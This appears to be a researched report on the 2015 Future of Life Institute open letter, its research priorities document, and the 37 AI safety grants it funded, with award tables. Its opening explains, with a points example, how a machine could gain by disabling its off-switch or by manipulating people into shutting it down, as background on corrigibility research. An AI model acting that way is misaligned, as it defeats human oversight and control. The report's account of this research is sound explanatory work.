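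The long-term part is about machines that have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a machine earns 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. If the machine loses 1 point for disabling the switch, disabling it is worth 9, so the machine does that. The document calls systems without this tendency "corrigible" and cites a paper led by Nate Soares of MIRI on designing utility functions for them. In the example, the designers could also award 10 points for a shutdown. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 10 points and disabling it 9. But the award has to be the right size, because with 12 points for a shutdown, the machine would score higher by getting people to switch it off.

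The research priorities document suggested studying whether heavy discounting of the future would reduce a machine's tendency to gather resources, which Russell had also described in San Juan. With a discount factor of 0.9, 100 points ten steps away count as about 35 now. With a factor of 0.5, they count as about 0.1, so the machine has little reason to accumulate anything for later. The document also proposed experiments on simple systems, which machine learning researchers could have started immediately.

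### How the document treated learning systems

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that learning makes verification harder. A designer who doesn't know the environment will want a system that learns, but the available guarantees for such systems were weak. The standard ones are "probably approximately correct" bounds, under which a learned rule has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the simplest case, where a learner picks a rule from a finite set H that fits all its training examples, the bound holds if the number of examples is at least (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

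A small neural network with a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With ε and δ both at 1%, the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples. Networks of this size often worked well with far fewer, but the theory did not guarantee that they would. The drafters called such sample sizes "prohibitively large". The formula also assumes that the data in use will be of the same kind as the training data, so it does not apply under distribution shift.

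The general idea of distribution shift appears in the document, though not by name. It is in the false assumption φ and again in the long-term part on validity, where the drafters asked how learned versions of human concepts would generalise in "radically new contexts". For example, a system might learn what counts as harm from reports of road accidents and then have to judge a drug that nobody has taken yet. The drafters said there had been little work on this and that both theory and experiments could help. It was a good question for the two groups to work on together, but it got only one short paragraph with a single reference, to a paper by the physicist Tegmark, while the paragraph on the foundations of reasoning has 13 references.

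The research priorities document does not discuss adversarial inputs. By 2014, researchers including Sutskever had shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. The document's security sections cover bugs and the use of machine learning by attackers and defenders, but not attacks that fool a network that has no bugs. This omission is surprising because Sutskever was at the conference.

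The references show a similar pattern. The January version has 95, and the table counts them in several ways.

| Counting rule | References |
|---|---|
| Appeared at a machine learning conference or in a machine learning journal | 5 |
| Mainly about a learning method or its use, wherever it appeared | 13 |
| About deep learning | 0 |
| Written by staff or founders of MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute | 11 |

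Borderline cases, such as a paper on data mining, could raise the 13 by one or two. All 11 references from the AI risk organisations are in the long-term half, and eight are MIRI's. Few people outside such organisations had written about the safety of very capable systems, so these counts don't prove that the drafters favoured MIRI's approach. Still, a deep learning researcher looking for a problem close to her own work would have found little to start from.

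The published article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), dropped a sentence from the January version that called for research into strong statements about the performance of machine learning algorithms. The cut also removed two of the five machine learning papers cited in January. The remaining three are all about inferring preferences from behaviour or choices, the one area where the machine learning literature clearly overlapped with the risk thinkers' interests. The cut may have been only for length, since the long-term half of the article still mentions "strong guarantees for machine learning methods" as a short-term priority.

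### Press coverage and objections

Many reporters made the letter sound more alarming than it was. Statt (2015), in the CNET story *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, described a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control, but the letter contains no such pledge. IFLScience put a caption about "terminators" under its picture, and CIO ran the calm headline *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* above a line about AI "developing beyond human control". Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, much more accurately described the tone of the 2015 documents as "predominantly upbeat".

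The press coverage annoyed the letter's supporters. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of lying about a harmless text. It reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed by the press's focus on superintelligence and said the institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. Musk then announced his 10 million dollar donation and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine added an update admitting that it had perhaps underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Reporters had misdescribed the letter, but they were not entirely wrong about the worries of some of the people behind it.

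AI researchers had practical reasons to dislike the publicity. In March 2015, Bengio said in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that people in his field worried about fear-mongering, and that someone who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. The article also mentioned the possible loss of investors and students. The next month, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that Steve Wozniak, Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were "poisoning the well" on a subject they didn't understand. Wozniak, Musk and Hawking had all signed the letter. This is a weak criticism of the letter itself, because many of its prominent signatories built AI systems for a living.

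Some critics went further and called the research agenda "anti-AI". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark replied in the conclusion of the AI Magazine article that they "vigorously contest" this description. They argued that more capable AI would affect society more, and that AI researchers had a duty to make this effect beneficial. The reply defends their motives well enough, but it doesn't address the more technical objection that research on very capable machines might be premature.

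The research priorities document compares research on AI that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks to home insurance. If a $300,000 house has a 0.3% chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $900, so even an unlikely fire justifies a modest premium. Likewise, the document argues, the chance of building such AI need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in research. But an insurer pays out after a fire, whereas early research helps only if it applies to the machines people eventually build. The comparison justifies some research, but it doesn't settle how much, or whether to spend the money on logic or on neural networks.

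### What the signatories agreed on

The letter's broad wording may have won signatures by leaving out points of disagreement. The signatories disagreed about superintelligence. Bart Selman, who contributed to both texts, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and raise near-term concerns. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and thought the subject was a job for "a few people". LeCun and Dileep George also played it down in the March article, and LeCun stressed how hard it would be to achieve even human-level AI.

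Other signatories had publicly expressed much greater worry than the letter did. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) compared the "rather modest" letter with a stronger warning by four signatories, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They had written that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Russell and Tegmark were also two of the three drafters of the priorities document.

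The research priorities document attached to the letter acknowledged disagreement about advanced AI. It said that estimates of the chance of success "vary widely", and it quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. It also quoted Horvitz on the possibility that superintelligent machines would "threaten humanity".

Selman and Russell agreed on at least one research problem. Selman told Popular Science that it was reasonable to study how to stop systems from achieving their goals in ways "dramatically different" from what people expected. This is essentially the problem of the robot vacuum cleaner, which Russell considered central. They differed on how bad the consequences could get and how urgent the work was, but they could have supported many of the same projects. For LeCun, Hinton and most of the others, the signatures alone don't show which of the priorities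 they supported, or whether they had read them.

A letter also probably did not have to be vague to be popular. Later in 2015 the institute worked with Russell and others on a letter that specifically demanded a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It drew over 22,000 signatures, including more than 3,000 from AI and robotics researchers, according to the institute's annual report. But opposition to such weapons was probably easier to find than agreement about superintelligence, so a blunter letter in January might still have lost LeCun's or Selman's signature.

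## How were the 37 grants funded and chosen?

Elon Musk's donation paid for most of the grants, and Open Philanthropy paid for the rest. Published totals range from $6 million to $11 million, mainly because they include different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Musk's pledge of January 2015, for the whole program |
| About $6 million | The part of the pledge available for the first round |
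| $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy's contribution to the first round |
| $11 million | The pledge plus Open Philanthropy's contribution, rounded |
| About $7 million | All the money available for the first round |
| $6,704,830 | The sum of the 37 awards |
| $6.5 million | The total on the institute's present web page |

The first-round money came to $7,186,000 ($6,000,000 + $1,186,000), roughly the $7 million that Tegmark (2015) announced on 1 July in *And the winners are…*. The Future of Life Institute gave the sum as $7.1 million in its annual report, but the 37 awards in that report add up to only $6,704,830, which leaves about $480,000 of the $7,186,000 unexplained. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a still lower total of $6.5 million. That may be the amount the researchers finally received, since the institute renewed its grants one year at a time and could cut them,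 but the institute doesn't say so.

Press reports added to the confusion. For example, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) counted the whole $7 million as part of Musk's donation, though about a sixth of it came from Open Philanthropy. The institute kept the other $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas turned out to be most promising, and spent half of it on the second round in 2018.

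The grants came to $6.7 million over three years, or about $2.2 million a year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that all organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million in 2014, the year before the conference, nearly all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The grants were therefore worth more per year than the whole field had spent in 2014. The paper estimates spending of $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, so the grants' yearly average was about a third of the 2016 figure.

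These estimates are rough. They leave out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, and they assume that the grant winners spent nothing in 2015, because universities take months to process grant money. The institute had paid out about $2.6 million in grants by the end of that year. The program was tiny compared with ordinary computer science. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) spent about $195 million on information and intelligent systems in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, and the grants equaled about 1% of that.

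### The call for proposals

The main rule in the call for proposals was that research had to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial". The Future of Life Institute explicitly excluded "the standard goal of making AI more capable". This rule is hard to apply because the same work can do both. If a researcher stops a self-driving car from missing pedestrians in snow, she makes the car more robust, but she also makes it better at driving, and its manufacturer would have been willing to pay for the work.

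The institute tried to address this by asking for research that nobody else would fund. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the NSF, DARPA (the US military's research agency) or a company. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) also warned researchers not to repackage their usual work, which it called "fishing for money". The institute promised to reject such proposals and to stop paying for any it had funded by mistake. Even so, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, and by 2017 it had become more concerned about researchers relabelling work they would have done anyway.

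To apply for a grant, a principal investigator (the researcher in charge of a project) did not need academic credentials, earlier publications on the subject or, in the first round, an institutional affiliation. Researchers from any country were eligible as long as they wrote in English.

Reviewers had to rate each proposal by its expected positive impact per dollar. For example, a $300,000 project with a 10% chance of a result worth 60 points would have an expected value of 6 points, or 2 points per $100,000. A $100,000 project with an 80% chance of a result worth 5 points would have an expected value of 4 points per $100,000. The cheaper project would rank higher, although its total expected value is lower. The institute said it would support risky research if the possible payoff was large enough, but a risky project with a large budget needed an especially large payoff to compete.

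The call described two kinds of grant. Project grants would be worth roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and last up to three years. Centre grants would be worth $500,000 to $1.5 million and fund new institutes studying AI policy. The institute also gave a rough forecast of how it would divide the money. The table compares this forecast with the awards, grouped into categories based on their titles and summaries.

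| Area | Expected share | Share of the awards |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% |
| Policy, including forecasting | 20% | 26% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 7% |
| Education, outreach and conferences | 15% | 7% |

A few projects are hard to classify by field. For example, moving a study of AI threats to the financial system from computer science to economics would shift three percentage points. Most of the policy money went to a new research centre under Nick Bostrom, which received $1.5 million, the most that the call allowed. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER would share this grant. So 22% of all the grant money went to two of the three institutes where most risk thinkers already worked.

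Universities usually add a charge for overheads, such as buildings and administration, to the cost of research. The institute capped this charge at 15%. A university that normally adds 50% would need $150,000 to pay for $100,000 of research, but only $115,000 under the cap. The cap let the institute fund more research with the same money, although it might have made universities less willing to accept the grants.

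### The first round of review

Applicants for a project grant had to send an initial proposal by 1 March, with a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget of up to 200 words and a CV. The institute put the number of proposals at nearly 300 in July and at over 300 in its annual report. Applicants requested $105 million in total. The institute planned to invite full proposals around 21 March, which left reviewers about three weeks.

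The institute kept the names of its external reviewers secret, which is normal in peer review. It described them as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some people from industry. According to its annual report, there were 16 grant reviewers.

One reviewer whose role is public is Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten of them advanced. Four of the ten won grants, and the panel rejected another four. Open Philanthropy's notes don't show whether the panel also rejected the last two or their applicants had already withdrawn.

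Open Philanthropy believes, but is not certain, that none of the ten proposals would have advanced without Amodei. It also treats the four successes as a sign that his involvement helped. This is weak evidence, because he seems to have taken part in the panel's later meetings too, so the final decisions were not an independent check on his judgement.

Open Philanthropy had not yet promised any money. It hoped that being a possible funder would give it more say in the process, and it did. But this put the institute in an awkward position, since it was asking Open Philanthropy for both money and frank advice. The institute polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals themselves, they thought the overall standard was strong but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate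 had implied.

### Small budgets and applicants' complaints

After the first round, the institute urged the finalists to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", in an email that Open Philanthropy quotes. The institute explained that it had many good applications and that its final reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 projects, and another significant increase for $100,000 projects. Open Philanthropy summarised this as advice that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which is slightly stronger than the email itself.

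The awards fit this advice. Of the 32 research project grants, 11 were for $100,000 or less, although the call had described that sum as roughly the minimum. Five were within $2,000 of $100,000. The median was about $130,000, and the largest, for Stuart Russell, was $342,727, well below the $500,000 that the call had mentioned. The average request across all of the roughly 300 applications was about $350,000, and the average award was about $181,000. The email probably explains some of the gap, but the reviewers could also cut budgets, and a few rejected proposals for large centres would have raised the average request.

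The small grants did not pay for much. Katja Grace won $49,310 for AI Impacts, her forecasting project at MIRI. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and another $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

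The applicants' complaints were mostly practical. Some did not understand which kinds of research were eligible. Others did not know whether or when to negotiate the 15% cap with their universities. Some worried about who was on the review panel, and some disliked the decision to give smaller grants to more people.

The most serious complaint was that applying was not worth the trouble. A full proposal could run to 15 pages, with a detailed budget, CVs for all the senior staff and the names of three referees, yet the grant might fund only half a researcher. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but others from leading institutions, whose proposals Open Philanthropy considered strong, dropped out between the rounds.

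Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask why, but it suggested that the pressure on budgets might be part of the reason and might also partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This guess is plausible because companies were competing hard for deep learning researchers in 2015, and these researchers had less need than most to write a long proposal for a small sum. If it is right, the institute's attempt to fund more people may have put off some of the machine learning researchers it most wanted to attract.

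### The final selection

The institute had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, which made the panel's work harder. All the projects would start in the same year, so a short project used up first-year money and left money for the later years unspent. For example, a one-year project costing $90,000 takes as much of the first year's budget as a three-year project costing $270,000, and it leaves $180,000 unused in the second and third years. Having the same researcher do the work over three years, at $30,000 a year, avoids this problem.

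Open Philanthropy's program officer, Howie Lempel, who had also been in San Juan, helped redesign the budgets in this way. Many of the applicants he approached agreed to extend their projects. He estimated that about ten projects would otherwise have lost some of their value. Open Philanthropy's own money did not have to follow the three-year pattern, so the panel could use it for projects that really were short.

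The restriction also caused trouble for the winners. The institute issued each three-year grant as three consecutive one-year grants, and it had warned applicants that a committee would read their annual reports and probably end or reduce some of the grants. Some winners said this made it harder to plan their work and to get their universities to approve new staff. A professor taking on a doctoral student needs to know that she can still pay the student in the third year.

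Full proposals were due on 17 May. Around then, Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals, and told the institute it planned to give at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the review panel's meeting in late June, where the awards were settled. They focused on the proposals that would be funded only if Open Philanthropy gave enough, and decided that $1,186,000 would be enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

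About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy made its decision. This fits the amount it gave, since eight grants of the average size, about $149,000, would total $1.19 million. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought these projects were very unlikely to have been funded without its money. By 2017 it was less sure, because the institute might have saved some of them by making other grants smaller. Open Philanthropy also took credit for the four projects that Amodei had helped through the first round. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between eight and twelve of the 37 grants may have depended on Open Philanthropy, which supplied a sixth of the money.

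### Winners who had been in San Juan

Fourteen of the 37 principal investigators appear on the Future of Life Institute's published list of conference participants: Bostrom, Christiano, Dietterich, Evans, Fallenstein, Grace, Parkes, Roff, Rossi, Russell, Selman, Steinhardt, Wallach and Weller. A count from the group photograph gives 13.

Applicants who had been at the conference did better than the others. Even if all 84 people named in the list or the photograph had applied, their 14 winners would give a success rate of 17%, compared with about 11% (23 out of 216) for everyone else. Many of the 84 were company staff, investors or organisers who probably did not apply, so the real difference was almost certainly larger. If 30 of them had applied, for example, the rates would have been 47% and 9%.

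The 14 received $3.57 million, or 53% of the money, much of it through Bostrom's centre grant. Excluding that grant, the other 13 made up 36% of the remaining winners and received 40% of the remaining money, so their grants were only slightly larger than average.

A higher success rate does not prove that the selection was unfair. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these questions and would probably write better proposals on them. Some also had an advantage without any wrongdoing. Russell, for instance, had helped draft the priorities document that the institute gave applicants as a guide, so he had a good idea of what kind of research it wanted. An outsider would have to compare the winning proposals with the rejected ones to separate merit from favouritism, and Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected ones.

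The institute and the grant recipients had many personal connections. Russell and Francesca Rossi, both on the institute's scientific advisory board, won the two largest project grants. Jaan Tallinn co-founded both the institute and CSER, which shared the centre grant, and CSER (2015) described Musk as its adviser when it welcomed his donation. Daniel Dewey helped run the competition while he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER's partner in the new centre. He later joined Open Philanthropy, which published his and one other person's opinions of the program in 2017.

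MIRI won two grants, one for Fallenstein and one for Grace, although the Future of Life Institute had said it would invite at most one full proposal from each "closely associated group of applicants". Grace's forecasting was quite separate from Fallenstein's mathematics, so the Future of Life Institute may reasonably have treated them as different groups.

Open Philanthropy, which had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports, concluded that the panel had consistently judged on quality "without unduly prioritizing" either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. This is the best-informed opinion available, but Open Philanthropy was not neutral. It had helped pay for the grants, and it disclosed that one applicant was a paid adviser and a friend of several of its staff. It also disclosed that five applicants were or had been associated with the Future of Humanity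 Institute, where one of its own analysts was a research associate. The Future of Life Institute's staff reviewed both of Open Philanthropy's accounts before publication.

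## Which of the 37 projects worked on learning systems?

Twelve of the 37 winning projects were mainly about learning systems and received $1.94 million, or 29% of the money. Another nine used learning, or something close to it, as part of a larger plan. Together, these 21 projects received 52.5% of the money. Only three investigators proposed to study neural networks. Their grants totaled $240,042, less than Percy Liang of Stanford received for a single project on other kinds of machine learning.

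These counts are original to this report. The Future of Life Institute sorted the awards only into project grants, a centre grant, and conference and education grants. A project counts here as work on learning systems if it is mainly about building, analysing or testing systems that get their behaviour from data or experience. The classification is based on each project's summary and technical abstract, so a project that later changed direction keeps its original class.

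A project is borderline if learning is a smaller part of the plan, or if it relies on some other way of fitting a system to data, such as data mining, probabilistic inference or choosing strategies by simulation. Borderline projects count under the generous reading but not the strict one.

| Investigator | Subject | Class | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | When an image-recognition network is likely to be wrong | Neural networks | $121,642 |
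| Herd | Whether a brain-like system keeps its goals as it learns | Neural networks | $98,400 |
| Sotala | Whether deep learning can acquire moral concepts | Neural networks | $20,000 |
| Russell | Learning human values with limited computing power | Other learning | $342,727 |
| Liang | Learning methods that cope with new conditions and detect failure | Other learning | $255,160 |
| Evans | Inferring the preferences of people who make mistakes | Other learning | $227,212 |
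| Dietterich | Acting safely when designers have not foreseen everything | Other learning | $200,000 |
| Parkes | Rules for groups of learning agents | Other learning | $200,000 |
| Steunebrink | Guiding machines that change themselves through experience | Other learning | $196,650 |
| Ziebart | Cautious predictions under distribution shift | Other learning | $134,247 |
| Rubinstein | Testing learning systems against attackers | Other learning | $98,532 |
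| Christiano | Machines that act as a human overseer would have acted | Other learning | $50,000 |
| Rossi | Ethical principles in decisions shared by people and machines | Borderline | $275,000 |
| Ermon | Probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy | Borderline | $250,000 |
| Conitzer | Moral judgement in AI | Borderline | $200,000 |
| Veloso | Robots that explain their actions | Borderline | $200,000 |
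| Weld | Planning without harmful side effects | Borderline | $200,000 |
| Wellman | Trading programs and financial stability | Borderline | $200,000 |
| Aiken | Proofs that inference programs are correct | Borderline | $100,813 |
| Ouyang | Producing programs from a user's examples | Borderline | $99,750 |
| Weller | AI agents that police other AI agents | Borderline | $50,000 |
| Fallenstein | Theory of aligned superintelligence | Technical, no learning | $250,000 |
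| Platzer | Verifying AI that controls cars, aircraft and robots | Technical, no learning | $200,000 |
| Kumar | Software for agents that reason about their successors | Technical, no learning | $36,750 |
| Selman | Complexity theory and superhuman AI | Technical, no learning | $24,950 |
| Bostrom | AI policy research centre | Non-technical | $1,500,000 |
| Wallach | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | Non-technical | $180,000 |
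| Roff | Human control of autonomous weapons | Non-technical | $136,918 |
| Wooldridge | A code of ethics for AI research | Non-technical | $125,000 |
| Cotton-Barratt | Which AI safety work to fund | Non-technical | $119,670 |
| Asaro | Legal liability for autonomous agents | Non-technical | $116,974 |
| Salamon | Reasoning workshop for AI students | Non-technical | $111,757 |
| Baum | Risk models of paths to superintelligence | Non-technical | $100,000 |
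| Steinhardt | Summer program for gifted school students | Non-technical | $88,050 |
| Webb | Tax and subsidy policy in an automated economy | Non-technical | $76,318 |
| Vardi | Summit on AI and the future of work | Non-technical | $69,000 |
| Grace | Forecasting AI progress | Non-technical | $49,310 |

The totals for each class are as follows.

| Class | Projects | Amount | Share of the money |
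|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 3 | $240,042 | 3.6% |
| Other learning | 9 | $1,704,528 | 25.4% |
| **Strict total** | **12** | **$1,944,570** | **29.0%** |
| Borderline | 9 | $1,575,563 | 23.5% |
| **Generous total** | **21** | **$3,520,133** | **52.5%** |
| Technical, no learning | 4 | $511,700 | 7.6% |
| Non-technical | 12 | $2,672,997 | 39.9% |

The grant for Bostrom's centre lowers all the learning shares. Without it, the strict share is 37% and the generous share is 68%. Among the 25 technical projects, the 12 in the strict count received 48% of the money.

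Some of these decisions are debatable. The word "learning" never appears in Paul Christiano's summary, but his system would have to predict what a human operator would have done. Open Philanthropy also grouped his project with Russell's and Evans's as attempts at value learning. Bas Steunebrink's self-modifying machines learn from experience, but many machine learning researchers might not have considered them part of the field. Moving both projects to the borderline class would leave ten in the strict count, with 25% of the money.

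Benja Fallenstein's project could arguably be counted the other way. Its abstract cites the priorities document on systems that can learn "from experience with human-like breadth", but the plan was to build toy models and formal foundations. The program's list of publications later included a paper on online learning (learning from data that arrives one piece at a time) by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and colleagues, so a count of results might differ somewhat from this count of proposals.

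### Two borderline cases

Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed to write inference programs together with mathematical proofs that they were correct. An inference program starts with a model of the world and updates the model's probabilities as it receives observations. Suppose a model gives a pump a 1% chance of being faulty, and a warning light comes on 90% of the time if the pump is faulty and 5% of the time if it isn't. When the light comes on, the chance of a fault rises to 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15%.

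The program's belief depends on data, so the generous count includes Aiken's project. But a person supplied the model, including the 90% and the 5%. A learning system would have estimated those numbers from records of earlier pumps, so the strict count leaves the project out.

Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova planned to put ethical principles and safety limits into systems in which people and machines make decisions together. Most of her abstract is about constraints that a designer writes by hand, with priorities among them and a procedure for resolving conflicts. For example, a hospital's scheduling program might have a strict rule against leaving a ward without a nurse and a weaker rule in favour of granting holiday requests. Her team also planned to develop ways for machines to learn ethical principles.

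Learning was therefore a real but small part of her plan. Her grant is also the largest borderline one, and without it the share under the generous count would fall to 48%. The claim that more than half the money went to learning systems depends on a few such sentences, so the strict count is safer.

### Learning without neural networks

Four of the other learning projects, led by Liang, Thomas Dietterich, Brian Ziebart and Benjamin Rubinstein, together received $687,939 to study systems that fail in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Liang, Dietterich and Ziebart all proposed work on distribution shift, although the priorities document had given the subject only one short paragraph. This suggests that they brought the problem from their own field rather than from the risk thinkers. Russell, Owain Evans and Christiano received $619,939 to study how machines could learn what people want.

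David Parkes of Harvard expected a future with many AIs that had different owners. He wanted to apply mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants still produce a good result. One of his test problems was the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has to choose between trying a new machine and playing the best one so far.

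The problem changes when several agents can see each other's results. Suppose an agent loses 5 points on average by testing a new machine, and the information is worth 3 points to each of four agents. The information is worth 12 points to the group, but no agent would give up 5 points to gain 3. A good mechanism would make the agents share the loss. Parkes also wanted them to learn from shared results without exposing their owners' private data, and the Future of Life Institute lists a 2016 paper on private bandit algorithms among the program's publications.

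Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed to study machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that work well in practice. He presented this as an alternative to mathematical proof, which he thought relied on unrealistic assumptions and ran into Löb's theorem, the obstacle Fallenstein was trying to overcome. The institute had funded two teams that disagreed about method, which was reasonable because nobody knew whose would succeed.

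Testing by experience can easily miss rare failures. A change that causes a disaster once in every 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of getting through 100 trials without one. Steunebrink planned to put machines under pressure during their early growth to see whether they still respected their constraints. That would help if the pressure resembled the conditions that cause the rare failure, but a designer may not know what those conditions are.

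### Li: knowing when a network is wrong

Fuxin Li of the Georgia Institute of Technology received $121,642 to study convolutional networks that recognise objects in pictures. These networks apply the same small filters across a whole picture, so they can find a wheel anywhere in it. In a summary for the Future of Life Institute announcement, Li complained that people understood very little about them. Excellent results took months of manual tuning, and pixel changes invisible to the human eye significantly raised the error rate. The priorities document had not discussed this second problem.

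Half the project was about training. A network usually learns from mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data. At each step, training replaces the network's adjustable numbers w with w − ηg. Here η sets the size of the step, and g is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) averaged over the B examples in the batch. The random noise in g is proportional to 1/√B, so a batch of 25 gives twice as much noise as a batch of 100.

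Li wanted to find out why and when this noisy procedure reaches high accuracy without overfitting. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones. Li planned to compare the effects of different batch sizes, then design a training procedure that needed less human intervention.

The other half was about confidence. A classification network typically turns its scores s into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), which makes them add up to 1. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs is given a photograph of a toaster, which scores 5 for cat and 1 for dog. The network's output is a 98% probability of a cat, because the formula divides all the probability between cat and dog and assigns none to "neither".

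Li proposed to estimate confidence in a prediction by measuring how far a new image lies from the data on which the trained network works well. Most combinations of pixels look like static, and recognisable photographs occupy only a thin region of the possible images. Li treated this region as a submanifold, roughly a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space. As a two-dimensional example, suppose all the training data lies along the line y = x. The point (3, 3.1) is only 0.07 from the line, while (3, 9) is 4.2 away. A robot could refuse to act on a prediction about the distant point.

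This should work better for toasters than for the invisible pixel changes that Li also worried about. If the original picture is on the submanifold, a tiny alteration can move it only a tiny distance away. Measuring the distance inside the network might help, since a small change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers.

Part of the project may have conflicted with the institute's rule against work that merely makes AI more capable. The research on confidence clearly fit the call for proposals, because a robot is safer if it can detect when its vision is unreliable. But a training procedure that fails less often and needs less tuning is useful to anyone who builds networks, for any purpose. Li would probably have had trouble separating the two lines of research, since both required a better understanding of how networks learn.

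### Herd: whether goals survive learning

Seth Herd of the University of Colorado received $98,400 to study a neural network model of how people make decisions based on their motivations. He expected builders of advanced AI to copy the brain's system for directing behaviour, because neuroscientists already knew a good deal about it. He asked whether such a system would stay safe as it learned more.

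He distinguished two ways it might change. In a simple version, a system scores a situation by the sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures how strongly a feature is present and each w is the value the system assigns to that feature. A companion robot, for example, might start with a value of 1 for smiling faces and 0 for everything else.

Motivational drift is a change in the values. The robot may learn that people smile when it hands out sweets, and gradually come to value handing out sweets even when nobody smiles. Representational drift is a change in the features. If more training makes the smile detector respond to any upward curve, the robot will start seeking bananas. An engineer who checked only the values would miss this change, because the value for "smiles" would still be exactly 1.

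Herd tested his model in a highly simplified environment and acknowledged that the system could not do useful tasks. The simplicity makes it easier to see what changed and why. If goals drift even in a toy world, designers of more powerful systems have a reason to worry, but stable goals there are only weak evidence about what happens when a system can learn much more. The work also matters less if developers build advanced AI without a brain-like motivational system, although Herd planned to test some non-biological variations.

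### Sotala: learning moral concepts

Kaj Sotala, who applied through the non-profit Theiss Research, received $20,000, the smallest of the 37 grants. He proposed a review of the relevant research and some experimental work. He probably could not have planned large experiments, since Grace's award was about two and a half times the size of his and she still expected to afford little more than one part-time researcher.

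Sotala argued that an AI system can respect human values only if its concepts are similar to people's. For example, people who tell a machine not to steal probably also don't want it to copy a customer's private files. If the machine learned "theft" only from stories about missing objects, its concept of theft might not cover copying, since the customer still has the files.

He planned to apply existing deep learning methods to moral concepts, which people use to define their values. He chose deep learning because the networks' internal representations seemed to have a hierarchical structure, as human concepts do. This similarity is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because two hierarchies can be arranged very differently, as those of a library and a supermarket are.

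Sotala also wanted to investigate how much reinforcement learning shapes people's concepts and values. If people form the concept of fairness partly through rewards and punishments, a network that learns only from labelled examples may miss something important.

### What the three projects published

The institute's selection of 43 publications includes nothing by Li, Herd or Sotala. The three may well have published elsewhere or later, since most of the selected papers date from 2015 and 2016, when the projects were in their first year or so. None of the 43 titles mentions neural networks or deep learning. Some of the other teams may have used networks in their experiments, but neural networks were not a prominent subject of the program's early research.

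### Why was there so little deep learning?

Open Philanthropy gave deep learning as an example of a cutting-edge topic that was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only Li's and Sotala's abstracts discussed deep learning by name, and their grants totaled $141,642, or 2% of the money. By 2015 deep learning had produced much of the progress that made the conference seem timely.

Neither funder has published a breakdown of the applications by method, so it is less clear whether the reviewers rejected deep learning proposals or received very few. About 12% of all applicants won a grant, so about 24 neural network proposals would be expected to produce three winners. If 60 of the roughly 300 applicants had proposed such work, three winners would suggest that the panel disliked it.

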